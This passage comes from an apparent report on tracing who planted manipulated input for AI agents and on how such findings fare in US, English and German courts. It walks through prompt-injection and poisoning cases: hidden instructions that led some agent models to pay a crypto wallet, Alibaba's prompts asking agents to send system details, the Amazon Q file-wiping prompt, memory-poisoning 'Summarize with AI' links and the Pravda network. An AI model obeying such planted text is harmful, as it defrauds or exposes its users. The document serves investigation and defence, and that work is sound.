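The Olympic indictment shows why an account alone doesn't identify the person responsible. The attackers stole the login of a database developer with the initials K.S. and used it from 4 January to 1 February 2018, so the logs would have shown four weeks of suspicious activity under an innocent person's name.

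The wiki edit has three main explanations: the employee knew the number was false, a fraudster deceived the employee, or someone else used the account. Investigators can compare the evidence they would expect to find under each.

| Record | Employee knew | Employee was deceived | Someone else used the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login from the employee's usual laptop | Likely | Likely | Unlikely, unless an intruder controlled the laptop |
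| An email with the false number, received before the edit | Unlikely, unless staged as an excuse | Likely | Unlikely |
| Employee busy elsewhere at 16:42 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Contact between the employee and the holder of the receiving account | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Suppose the login came through a commercial VPN, from a browser the account had never used. The wiki asked only for a password. The employee's laptop was on the office network all afternoon, and a recorded video call shows the employee presenting figures to colleagues from 16:35 to 16:50. The company's web logs show that on 27 February the laptop sent data to a fake copy of the company's login page. No earlier email or chat contains the false number.

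Most likely, someone stole the password on 27 February and used it on 3 March. But an employee who wanted to look like a victim could have visited the fake page on purpose and given the password to an accomplice. The video call fits both explanations, and so do the VPN and the new browser, because an accomplice would leave the same traces. Investigators could check whether other staff received the same phishing email and whether the thief tried their accounts too. If six colleagues received it and two of their accounts show logins through the same VPN, a staged theft becomes much less plausible.

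A fair summary of that result would be "moderate confidence that the employee did not make the edit." The investigators still cannot name the person who did. They have the fake page's domain, the VPN address and the receiving bank account, and the police will need all three before the companies holding the matching records delete those records.

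## What investigators established in known incidents

The payment case is hypothetical, so its logs are complete. Investigators of real incidents are often outsiders working from public records, and they usually find the planted material before anyone has traced a bad output to it. In the eight incidents below, some investigators identified a company or person by name, while others found only a username or a website.

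### Who runs the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of several hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Russian social media posts for readers in other countries. Chatbots that search the web sometimes cite them. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, analysed 193 of the sites in *Portal Kombat* (2024) and found that they shared one digital infrastructure. It then identified TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, Crimea, as having a central role in creating and running them. Much of the evidence came from old copies of pages in public web archives:

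- Archived copies of some older sites show TigerWeb's logo at the bottom of the page, next to the Russian for "development and technical support". The earliest that VIGINUM found date from 2016.
- Copies from 2014 show a Gmail address that belongs to Yevgeny Shevchenko, TigerWeb's founder.
- TigerWeb's own website lists cities it serves. The entry for Luhansk leads to a page whose address contains the name of one of the network's news sites.
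- Whoever registered the sites did it in bursts, with 25 on 2 December 2013 at intervals of under three minutes, and 30 within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. That suggests one operator with an automated process.

To frame TigerWeb by putting its logo on the sites, a forger would have had to start years before the investigation. The company did not control the archived copies. TigerWeb's name and Shevchenko's address have since disappeared from the live sites. A year after the first investigation, DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, also linked the network to TigerWeb by analysing the websites.

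The logo and the Gmail address appear only on the older sites, which mostly covered Russian and Ukrainian towns. The sites that chatbots cite belong to a newer group with "pravda" in their names. The case against TigerWeb over the newer sites therefore also depends on the shared infrastructure.

The link to the Russian state is weaker. VIGINUM compared the network with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Both operations almost stopped creating sites at the end of 2013 and started again around the beginning of 2019, and the Pravda sites reused some Inforos material. VIGINUM also saw 304 automated accounts from another Russian campaign share six of the network's articles. But anyone can share an article, and VIGINUM offers an innocent explanation for TigerWeb's pause: Shevchenko took another job and then launched the company.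 VIGINUM concluded only that TigerWeb might be working for an unidentified client.

The EU went further and imposed sanctions on nine people and six organisations through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443*, dated 15 July 2025. *Russian hybrid threats*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, names Shevchenko and TigerWeb among them. In a draft of the decision from the week before, the Council held Shevchenko responsible for supporting policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". The draft's single paragraph of reasons for listing him mentions his company and the network, but not who paid for the work or gave the orders. It doesn't mention AI either, so the EU did not sanction him for manipulating chatbots.

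### Did the network target chatbots on purpose?

Even if TigerWeb runs the sites, that does not establish their purpose. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said in March 2025 that the network was deliberately trying to get into the material that chatbots retrieve, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the target was chatbots rather than human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had suggested the same aim a month earlier, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

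NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. As evidence of intent, it cited a talk by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia. But the Council of the European Union (2025) links Dougan to a different network called CopyCop, so his remarks are weak evidence of what TigerWeb wanted.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer data voids as another explanation. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds whatever else is there. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

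| Questions | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| 5 written to match obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| 3 about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions, whereas they appeared only where better sources were missing. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

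Their results are good evidence that people asking ordinary questions rarely see these sites in a chatbot's answer, but much weaker evidence about intent. A planted text that a system finds by searching affects only questions close to it, so a deliberate attacker would also succeed mainly on obscure topics. An attacker might choose those topics for that reason, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing so. The third row of the table also rests on only three questions, and almost all the citations came from Copilot. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

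Lawfare argues that some chatbot errors are a side effect of propaganda spreading across the web, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The network's first sites date from 2013, too early to have been built for chatbots, but TigerWeb may have later begun using them to influence chatbots. Instructions from a client, or pages that only AI crawlers could see, would be much better evidence of that than another count of citations.

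### Planted text that names whoever benefits

Some planted texts contain the name of the person or company they are meant to help. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as an instruction to give only a positive review. The authors' names were on the first page, so identifying them took no forensic work. The names don't show which co-author typed the instruction or whether the others knew. To find out, an investigator would need the manuscript's edit history.

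The authors who responded disagreed about whether including the hidden text was wrong. One called it inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference, while another defended it as a way to counter lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. That defence is not very convincing for this wording, because an instruction to praise the paper does not expose a reviewer who uses AI, and it helps the authors if nobody notices.

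Companies have used a similar trick on AI assistants that store facts about their users between conversations. In a report of 10 February 2026, Microsoft described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt is a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or the best one in its field. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, including a security vendor.

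Microsoft concluded that real businesses, not hackers or scammers, were behind every case. It traced the technique to two free tools, a code package called CiteMET and a website that generates the links. Their makers promote them as a way to get a brand into an AI's memory. These tools explain why 31 companies used such similar wording, which an investigator might otherwise have attributed to a single group.

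Microsoft did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check its attribution. A company's name in a prompt shows who stands to gain, but a marketing agency or a website plugin may have added the button without the company understanding what the button did. A rival could also send out such links to embarrass the company, though that would be unlikely if the button were found on the company's own website.

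In these cases the prompt arrives from the user's account as if the user had typed it, so an investigator who looked only at the assistant's conversation log could blame the victim. The record of the click on the link shows where the prompt came from. Microsoft published searches for finding such clicks in its own security software, but they go back 30 days at most, while a false "memory" may affect recommendations for much longer. Microsoft also found that the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, so a link in someone's inbox doesn't prove that the assistant stored anything.

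### Cases that stop at an account or a website

In July 2025 someone added code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. The code would start the assistant with permission to use all its tools and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* is the best public reconstruction of a planted prompt. It traces the change through GH Archive, a public record of activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, which still had entries that someone had deleted from GitHub.

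| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The account lkmanka58 posts an insulting complaint about Amazon Q |
| 13 July, 19:26 | Another account, atonaamz, adds an apparently harmless backup file |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the malicious prompt in that file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the build script so that releases, but not test versions, include the file |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon publishes version 1.84.0 with the change |
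| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon publishes version 1.85.0 without it |

*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirms that the attacker changed the extension's code using a GitHub access token held by Amazon's build service. The token had more permissions than it needed. AWS did not name anyone.

The hacker gave a different account of how the attack began. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker claimed to have simply submitted a proposed change to the project in late June, from an account with no special access. Zenity searched the archive for June and found no activity by lkmanka58 in that project. The hacker may have used another account, or may have lied. Zenity also could not tell whether atonaamz was a bystander. The malicious build change reused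 the exact description of an earlier change by atonaamz, possibly as a disguise, so an investigator who relied on such similarities could have accused an innocent developer.

The hacker's intent is just as hard to establish. AWS found that the code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error. According to SC Media, the hacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective" as a warning about Amazon's poor security. The code can't confirm this, because a deliberate error would look the same as a careless one.

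Some of the evidence soon disappeared. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reported that AWS seemed to be deleting public traces of the attacker's activity. The lkmanka58 account also disappeared, along with a project from 13 June built to gain access to an Amazon cloud account. That project is known only because a researcher happened to look at it the day before it disappeared.

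Two months later, Koi Security found a malicious tool for AI agents called postmark-mcp. The tool let agents send email through the service Postmark using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside programs. From version 1.0.16, it also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The tool was corrupted, but the agent worked as intended and read nothing false, so this was not strictly a case of manipulated input. A user who found the leak would still have had to investigate it the same way.

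The cause was easy to find because the publisher had added a single line between two versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives the publisher's username as phanpak and the receiving address as phan@giftshop.club. The shared "phan" suggests that the publisher also controlled the address. The name is easy to fake, but an attacker who used someone else's working address would have sent the stolen emails to that person. Investigators could next ask the domain's registrar and host for a customer's name.

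Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package and that the publisher had impersonated it. It also said the publisher released 15 clean versions to build trust. ThaiCERT dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the trust-building may have lasted only two days. A signature on the package would have helped only users who checked whether the signer was really Postmark.

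The websites that Zscaler found in July 2026 provide even less evidence. Mascellino describes two campaigns. One used a site disguised as the documentation for a Python code library, with instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into a cryptocurrency wallet. The other used an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions for agents to treat it as the genuine site. The operators placed the instructions outside the visible page or in data that only machines read, and pushed the sites up the search results.

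Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. Two other models judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they couldn't compare it with the real one. These tests show that the text can cause a payment but not how many real agents paid, although anyone can look up a public wallet's incoming transfers on most blockchains. Mascellino names no operator for either site. The wallet is the best lead for the first campaign because its owner will probably want to convert the money into ordinary currency, and many exchanges check customers' identities. The DeBank copy was only designed to rank well, so investigators may have only the domain records.

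### When the source is a known organisation or employee

In the clearest case of a corrupted tool reply, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending it. In early December 2026, a developer who used an AI agent to manage services at Alibaba Cloud noticed that ordinary queries were failing. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent instead received 7,153 bytes of English text with instructions to send details the queries did not need, such as the computer's login name, its public IP address and the agent's own instructions.

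There were three obvious suspects: a tampered copy of Alibaba's command-line tool, someone intercepting the connection, and Alibaba itself. The developer tested them in turn:

1. A separate program, which checked the server's certificate, got the same text. The certificate was valid for Alibaba's own domain.
2. The developer's computer had no extra certificates that would have let someone read and alter the traffic.
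3. The text also appeared in a program other than Alibaba's tool, but only if the request carried the tool's exact identifying string. After small changes to the string, the server returned ordinary errors.

The third test is a form of replay. By changing one detail at a time, the developer showed that the server's reply depended on which program appeared to have sent the request. But all the tests came from one person's computer, and another user on the same forum could not reproduce the result. Alibaba could have denied everything on this evidence alone, because the developer had no signed copy of the reply.

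On 2 December, Alibaba acknowledged that it had sent the prompts. It called them a security measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The reason they were sent is less clear. Alibaba blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer got the text after a single request with the right identifying string. Alibaba may have flagged the account after the earlier hour of heavy use. Nothing published so far shows that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any.

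No public case of poisoned fine-tuning data closely resembles the 12 invoices in the payment case. The nearest example is probably from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging the training of its AI models and dismissed the intern in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported posts on Chinese social media alleging that the intern had planted harmful code and caused up to $10 million in damage.

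In November, ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the allegation as a deliberate attack on the infrastructure used to train large language models. The company demanded 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). It alleges that Tian altered code and made other unauthorised changes, but it rejected the rumours about the scale of the damage (Digital Watch, *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*).

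ByteDance could identify a suspect much more easily than the outsiders who investigated Amazon Q, because an employer controls its own training systems, can read their access logs and knows which employee holds each account. The company still has to prove that Tian made the changes, that they were deliberate and that they caused the loss. Public reports describe the company's claims but not the logs behind them, and the alleged interference was with code and training runs, not false examples in the data. The case is therefore a poor guide to how well anyone can trace a learned behaviour to its source.

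### How far each investigation got

The table orders the cases by the furthest link that investigators have reached in public.

| Case | Furthest link | Main evidence | Still open or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites aimed at payment agents (2026) | Websites and a wallet | Hidden text, payment instructions | Who runs them, and how many agents paid |
| Amazon Q (2025) | A GitHub account | Public record of code changes | Who used it, and whether the fault was deliberate |
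| postmark-mcp (2025) | A publisher account and an email address | Comparison of package versions | Who controlled them |
| Instructions to AI reviewers (2025) | Groups of named authors | Names on the papers | Which author added the text, and who knew |
| ByteDance (2024) | A named former intern, as alleged | The employer's accusation | Whether the claims are true |
| Prompts for AI memory (2026) | 31 companies, which Microsoft did not name | Company names in the links | Who added each prompt, and whether it worked |
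| Alibaba Cloud (2026) | The company | A developer's tests and the company's admission | Why a single request was enough |
| Pravda network (since 2013) | A company and its founder; the EU also links them to Russian state policy | Archived pages and shared infrastructure | Who pays, and whether chatbots were a target |

Names were easiest to find when the source needed to be recognisable. A company has to give its name to get an AI to recommend it, and researchers want credit for their papers. ByteDance already knew its intern, and Alibaba's text came from Alibaba's own domain. TigerWeb is the main exception, and it left its logo and its founder's address on pages years before anyone looked for them. Technical skill does not explain the difference between the top and the bottom of the table. The postmark-mcp backdoor was one line long, and its author remains publicly unknown.

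The people behind the unattributed cases used accounts or websites that didn't require a real name. GitHub, the package registry, the domain registrars and the exchanges may have records that identify them, but security researchers can't compel anyone to hand those over. AWS or the police may also know more than they have published.

Investigators traced five of these eight cases to a person or an organisation, but that doesn't show how often they succeed in general, because somebody had to notice each attack, recognise it as one and decide to publish it. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise striking finds, while a business that loses money to a planted document may prefer to dismiss a contractor quietly. Microsoft's search could find only prompts in emailed links that contained telltale words such as "remember". It would have missed a false account number, and a company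 that paid the wrong account might still think it was a typing error.

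## Getting technical findings admitted in court

Suppose the payment case reaches a US federal court. The judge first rules on admissibility, which is whether the court will consider an exhibit at all. Only afterwards does the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decide how much to believe. Four exhibits from the investigation would meet different objections:

| Exhibit | What the party offering it has to show | Likely objection |
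|---|---|---|
| Run log | It is the agent's real log, and the copy is exact | The company kept the log and could have changed it |
| Traceback score | The method is reliable, and the expert applied it properly | Nobody knows its error rate in a case like this |
| Watermark test | The same, for a test that only the provider can run | The other side can't check the result |
| Cyber attribution report | A witness can defend its conclusions under questioning | It relies on unnamed or secret sources |

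### The run log

The company must first authenticate the log. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), the company can authenticate a machine-generated record by describing the process that made it and showing that the process produces accurate results. An engineer might explain how the recorder builds its hash chain and confirm that an outside party received the final hash on the day of the payment. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. If an intruder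 controlled the recorder, the company's log may be authentic but full of false entries.

Two rules from 2017 can spare the engineer from testifying in court that a record is authentic. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies in writing that a system produces accurate records. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that a copy matches the original, normally by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate, and can still argue that the information in an authentic record is unreliable.

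The log also has to get past the hearsay rule. Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. US courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. A single log can contain several kinds of entry:

- **Times, hashes and tool calls.** Courts usually don't treat these as hearsay, because software recorded them and no person made a statement.
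- **The wiki passage.** The company offers it to show what the agent read, not to prove that the account number was right. For that purpose it isn't hearsay.
- **A clerk's note saying "I checked the number by phone".** This is hearsay if the company uses it to prove that the clerk checked.
- **The agent's own explanation of the payment.** The hearsay rule covers statements by people, so it probably doesn't apply, although the other side can't cross-examine the agent either.

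The clerk's note may be admissible under the business-records exception. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record at about the time it happened, and the company must make and keep such records routinely. The other side can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the method was untrustworthy. The exception usually doesn't cover a report that a consultant writes for the lawsuit.

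If the contractor claims that the company forged the log with AI, Rule 901's low standard still applies. Under a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), the contractor would instead have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and the company would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter thinks could support such a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps and a missing original file.

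The committee has so far seen no urgent need for this rule. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. That figure excludes forgeries that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas indictment based on fabricated recordings from an informant, which the committee heard about only because one judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings.

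### Chain of custody

The chain of custody is the record of who held an exhibit, when, and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. Its custody record gives each item a unique identifier and lists who accessed the item, when, where and why, along with any unavoidable change and the name of the person responsible for it.

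Suppose an employee copied the wiki to a laptop on Tuesday and hashed the copy on Friday. The hash can show that nobody has changed the copy since Friday, but the other side will ask about the three days before. US judges usually let the jury decide how much such a gap matters. They are more likely to exclude the copy if there are signs of tampering.

The guideline also calls for repeatable results: the same method, with the same tools under the same conditions, should give the same answer. Copying a file easily meets that test, but replaying a payment on a hosted model may not, because the answers vary from run to run. Investigators should therefore keep every raw reply from every replay, including the runs in which the agent paid the right account. An expert who kept only the runs that went wrong would have trouble defending the count of failures.

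### Traceback scores and the Daubert factors

An expert has to present a traceback score, because a jury can't judge one unaided. Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts, the method is reliable, and the expert has applied it reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judging a scientific method, none of which is decisive on its own. The Court later extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts.

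RAGOrigin, which searches a knowledge database for planted texts, would have a mixed record:

| Factor | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Zhang and colleagues tried it on seven datasets and fifteen attacks, and another team tested it too | The other team found that it did poorly when an attack needed four texts together |
| Known error rate | On five standard datasets it flagged at most 3% of innocent texts and missed under 1% of planted ones | About half of the texts it had to sort were planted, which is unlikely in a real wiki |
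| Peer review | Security conferences review research on such methods | Reviewers assess the research, not its use in one lawsuit |
| Standards for using it | The steps are public, so another expert can follow them | No professional standard says when to use it or how to report the result |
| General acceptance | It combines familiar techniques, such as similarity search and clustering | The field is only a few years old, and forensic laboratories do not seem to have adopted it |

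The error rate is the most serious problem. The published figures assume that there was an attack, so the expert can't use them to show that there was one. A judge who took "3%" as the chance that the wiki page was innocent would be misreading the research.

The company could measure the procedure's error rate itself. It might collect 100 wrong answers whose causes it already knows, and have someone who doesn't know the causes run the whole procedure, including the replays. If that person never blames the wrong text, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a procedure with a 3% error rate would get through 100 cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 1% the same way takes about 300 cases. The test cases should resemble the disputed one, so a procedure that works on general questions might need a new test on supplier records.

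Replaying the payment with the disputed wiki passage and again with the earlier version is still a better exhibit than RAGOrigin's output, because the contractor's or the employee's expert can repeat the replay and dispute its settings. The company's expert can explain that the team used RAGOrigin to find the page but base the opinion on the replay, so that doubts about RAGOrigin matter much less.

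The expert's conclusions also have to stay within what the data support. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court confirmed that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too wide. The replay supports the conclusion that this passage caused the payment, but the claim that someone planted the passage needs separate evidence, such as the edit history.

Some US states apply the older *Frye* test instead of *Daubert*. *Frye* depends mainly on whether specialists generally accept the method, so it would be harder for new traceback tools to pass.

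### A watermark test

A watermark test has a formula and a calculable false positive rate, which should help get it admitted under Daubert. But the provider holds the key, so one of its employees may be the only person who can run and explain the test. Brinsa reports that at the committee's meeting in October 2026, OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, acknowledged that every company has its own watermarking system and that these systems will never be completely reliable. An opposing lawyer would quote those remarks.

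A blind test would answer part of the objection without revealing the watermark key. The two sides could give the provider 500 texts of the same length as the disputed one, some from its model and some from elsewhere, without saying which were which. The provider would mark each text as watermarked or not, and the court would learn how often the provider was wrong. The set should include human-written texts that the model had polished.

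A jury may mistake a watermark test's tiny false positive rate for the chance that the defendant is innocent. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. A judge might therefore exclude a watermark that can't identify a user if the only dispute is who wrote the text.

### A cyber attribution report

A report that attributes the theft to a hacking group contains statements by analysts who may not be in court, so it is hearsay if the company offers it to prove its conclusion. The simplest solution is to call one of the analysts as an expert. The analyst would have to explain what links the activity to that group and answer questions about planted clues. The official note to Rule 702 requires a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, so stating "high confidence"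 is not enough. An analyst whose employer has written rules for naming groups, as Unit 42 does, can at least show that the team followed them.

In civil cases, a hearsay exception also lets courts admit factual findings from government reports of official investigations, unless something suggests that the findings are untrustworthy. Prosecutors can't use this exception against a defendant.

Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that letting a forensic expert present an absent analyst's findings to the jury could violate this right. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such findings without disclosing them, and that most seem to say no. The right covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use in a prosecution. A report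 that a security company sent its customers a year before the theft might not count, but one that police commissioned for the trial probably would.

### AI output without an expert: proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 would apply to an expert who relied on a chatbot to attribute responsibility. It doesn't clearly apply to an employee who only pastes the run logs into a chatbot and tells the court that its output identified the contractor as responsible. That output could be unfounded, as the unsupported assertions in the tests by Yun and colleagues showed.

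The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment on 15 August 2025 would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

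Supporters of proposed FRE 707 argued that parties should not be able to avoid the rules on experts by choosing not to call one. The American College of Trial Lawyers took this view, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

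Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout (WLF, 2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, also found the rule too broad. Others thought there was no problem to solve yet. Some wanted separate standards for machines, but then a court would apply one set of rules to AI output presented by an expert and another to AI output presented without one.

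Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". Her answer is convincing because an extra condition can hardly make such evidence easier to use.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule. It redrafted it instead:

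- The rule would cover "a product of artificial intelligence" rather than anything machine-generated.
- The party offering it would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result.
- In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests.
- The other side would have to get reasonable notice.

Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable, although studies showing a low error rate could compensate for the missing explanation. Lawyers can already use these questions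 to challenge a traceback score or a watermark test.

The committee took up both AI drafts again at its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the purpose as deciding whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. The meeting opened with a panel of technical experts on deepfakes and does not appear to have produced a final decision on either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

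A redrafted Rule 707 would need another round of public comment, which the committee's parent body would have to approve. That body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed using the hearsay rule to fill the gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit, which no current rule directly prevents. Furman's committee thinks hearsay is the wrong tool because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the inability to cross-examine could equally be a reason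 to exclude the chatbot's accusation.

### England and Wales: the presumption that computers work

English courts apply a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Between 1984 and 1999, a statute instead required prosecutors to prove that the computer that produced their evidence had worked properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical for complex systems, and the presumption took its place.

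The Post Office Horizon scandal shows the danger of presuming that a computer works correctly. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, often showed money missing from local post offices. More than 900 people who ran or worked in them were convicted in cases based on its figures. The presumption meant that prosecutors didn't have to prove Horizon reliable at the outset. The defendants had to point to a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records that could have revealed one. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

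The presumption was only part of the cause. The Court of Appeal put much of the blame on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Each made the other worse, because a defendant needs evidence to rebut the presumption and can't produce it without seeing the error records.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. Its call for evidence covered criminal cases and distinguished evidence software generates from material a device merely records, such as a text message or photograph. An agent's run log contains both kinds. No replacement for the presumption appears to have taken effect since.

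The presumption that a computer was working properly fits a language model badly. An accounting program that adds up the same entries and gets two different totals is faulty, but an AI agent can give two different answers to the same prompt while working as its makers intended. In the payment case, the agent sent money to the wrong account because it followed the text it read. It would be true that the computer was working properly, but that would not establish who was responsible. To avoid another Horizon scandal, an English court should give the accused employee access to the wiki's database logs before it presumes that the edit history is correct.

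### Germany: free evaluation of evidence

Judges decide German civil cases without a jury, and few rules exclude technical evidence in advance. Under Section 286 of the code of civil procedure, the court must consider the whole hearing and the evidence and decide whether it is convinced that a claim is true. A traceback report that the company commissioned would count as part of the company's argument. The court normally appoints its own expert, who would examine the logs and might repeat the replays.

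The court is therefore more likely than a US court to consider a weak method, but it may give the method little weight. Much depends on whether the court can find an expert who understands these systems.

Under the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, courts presume that a timestamp from a qualified provider shows the correct time and that nobody has changed the data since. If the company had obtained such a timestamp for its log's final hash on the day of the payment, the contractor would have to disprove the date.

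### Access to models, logs and secret sources

The other side can test a technical finding only if it can see what the expert used. In US civil cases, an expert's report has to disclose the facts and data behind the opinion, and a party can demand records from outside companies. Courts can order AI providers to produce records too. In November 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

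In criminal cases, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and let the defence inspect material that is important for preparing its case. These duties mainly cover what the prosecution holds. If a model provider has the only copy of the request logs, the defence may need a separate court order to obtain them.

Companies often object that their software is a trade secret. Judges can respond with a protective order, which lets the defence's expert examine the software but not publish or copy it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant access under a protective order to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed samples of DNA. Source code would be less useful for a language model, since it reveals little about why the model output one account number rather than another. The defence would gain more from the exact model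 version, its settings, the complete prompt and enough access to run several hundred replays. For poisoned fine-tuning data, it would also need the training examples, or permission for its expert to retrain the model on the provider's computers.

Attribution evidence may come from sources that a government does not want to disclose in court, such as spies, intercepted messages or a hacking method it still uses. US prosecutors faced this problem after the FBI hacked visitors to Playpen, a child-abuse website, to learn their real internet addresses. In one resulting case, *United States v. Michaud*, the government refused to show the defence the full hacking code. The judge excluded the evidence in 2016, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year.

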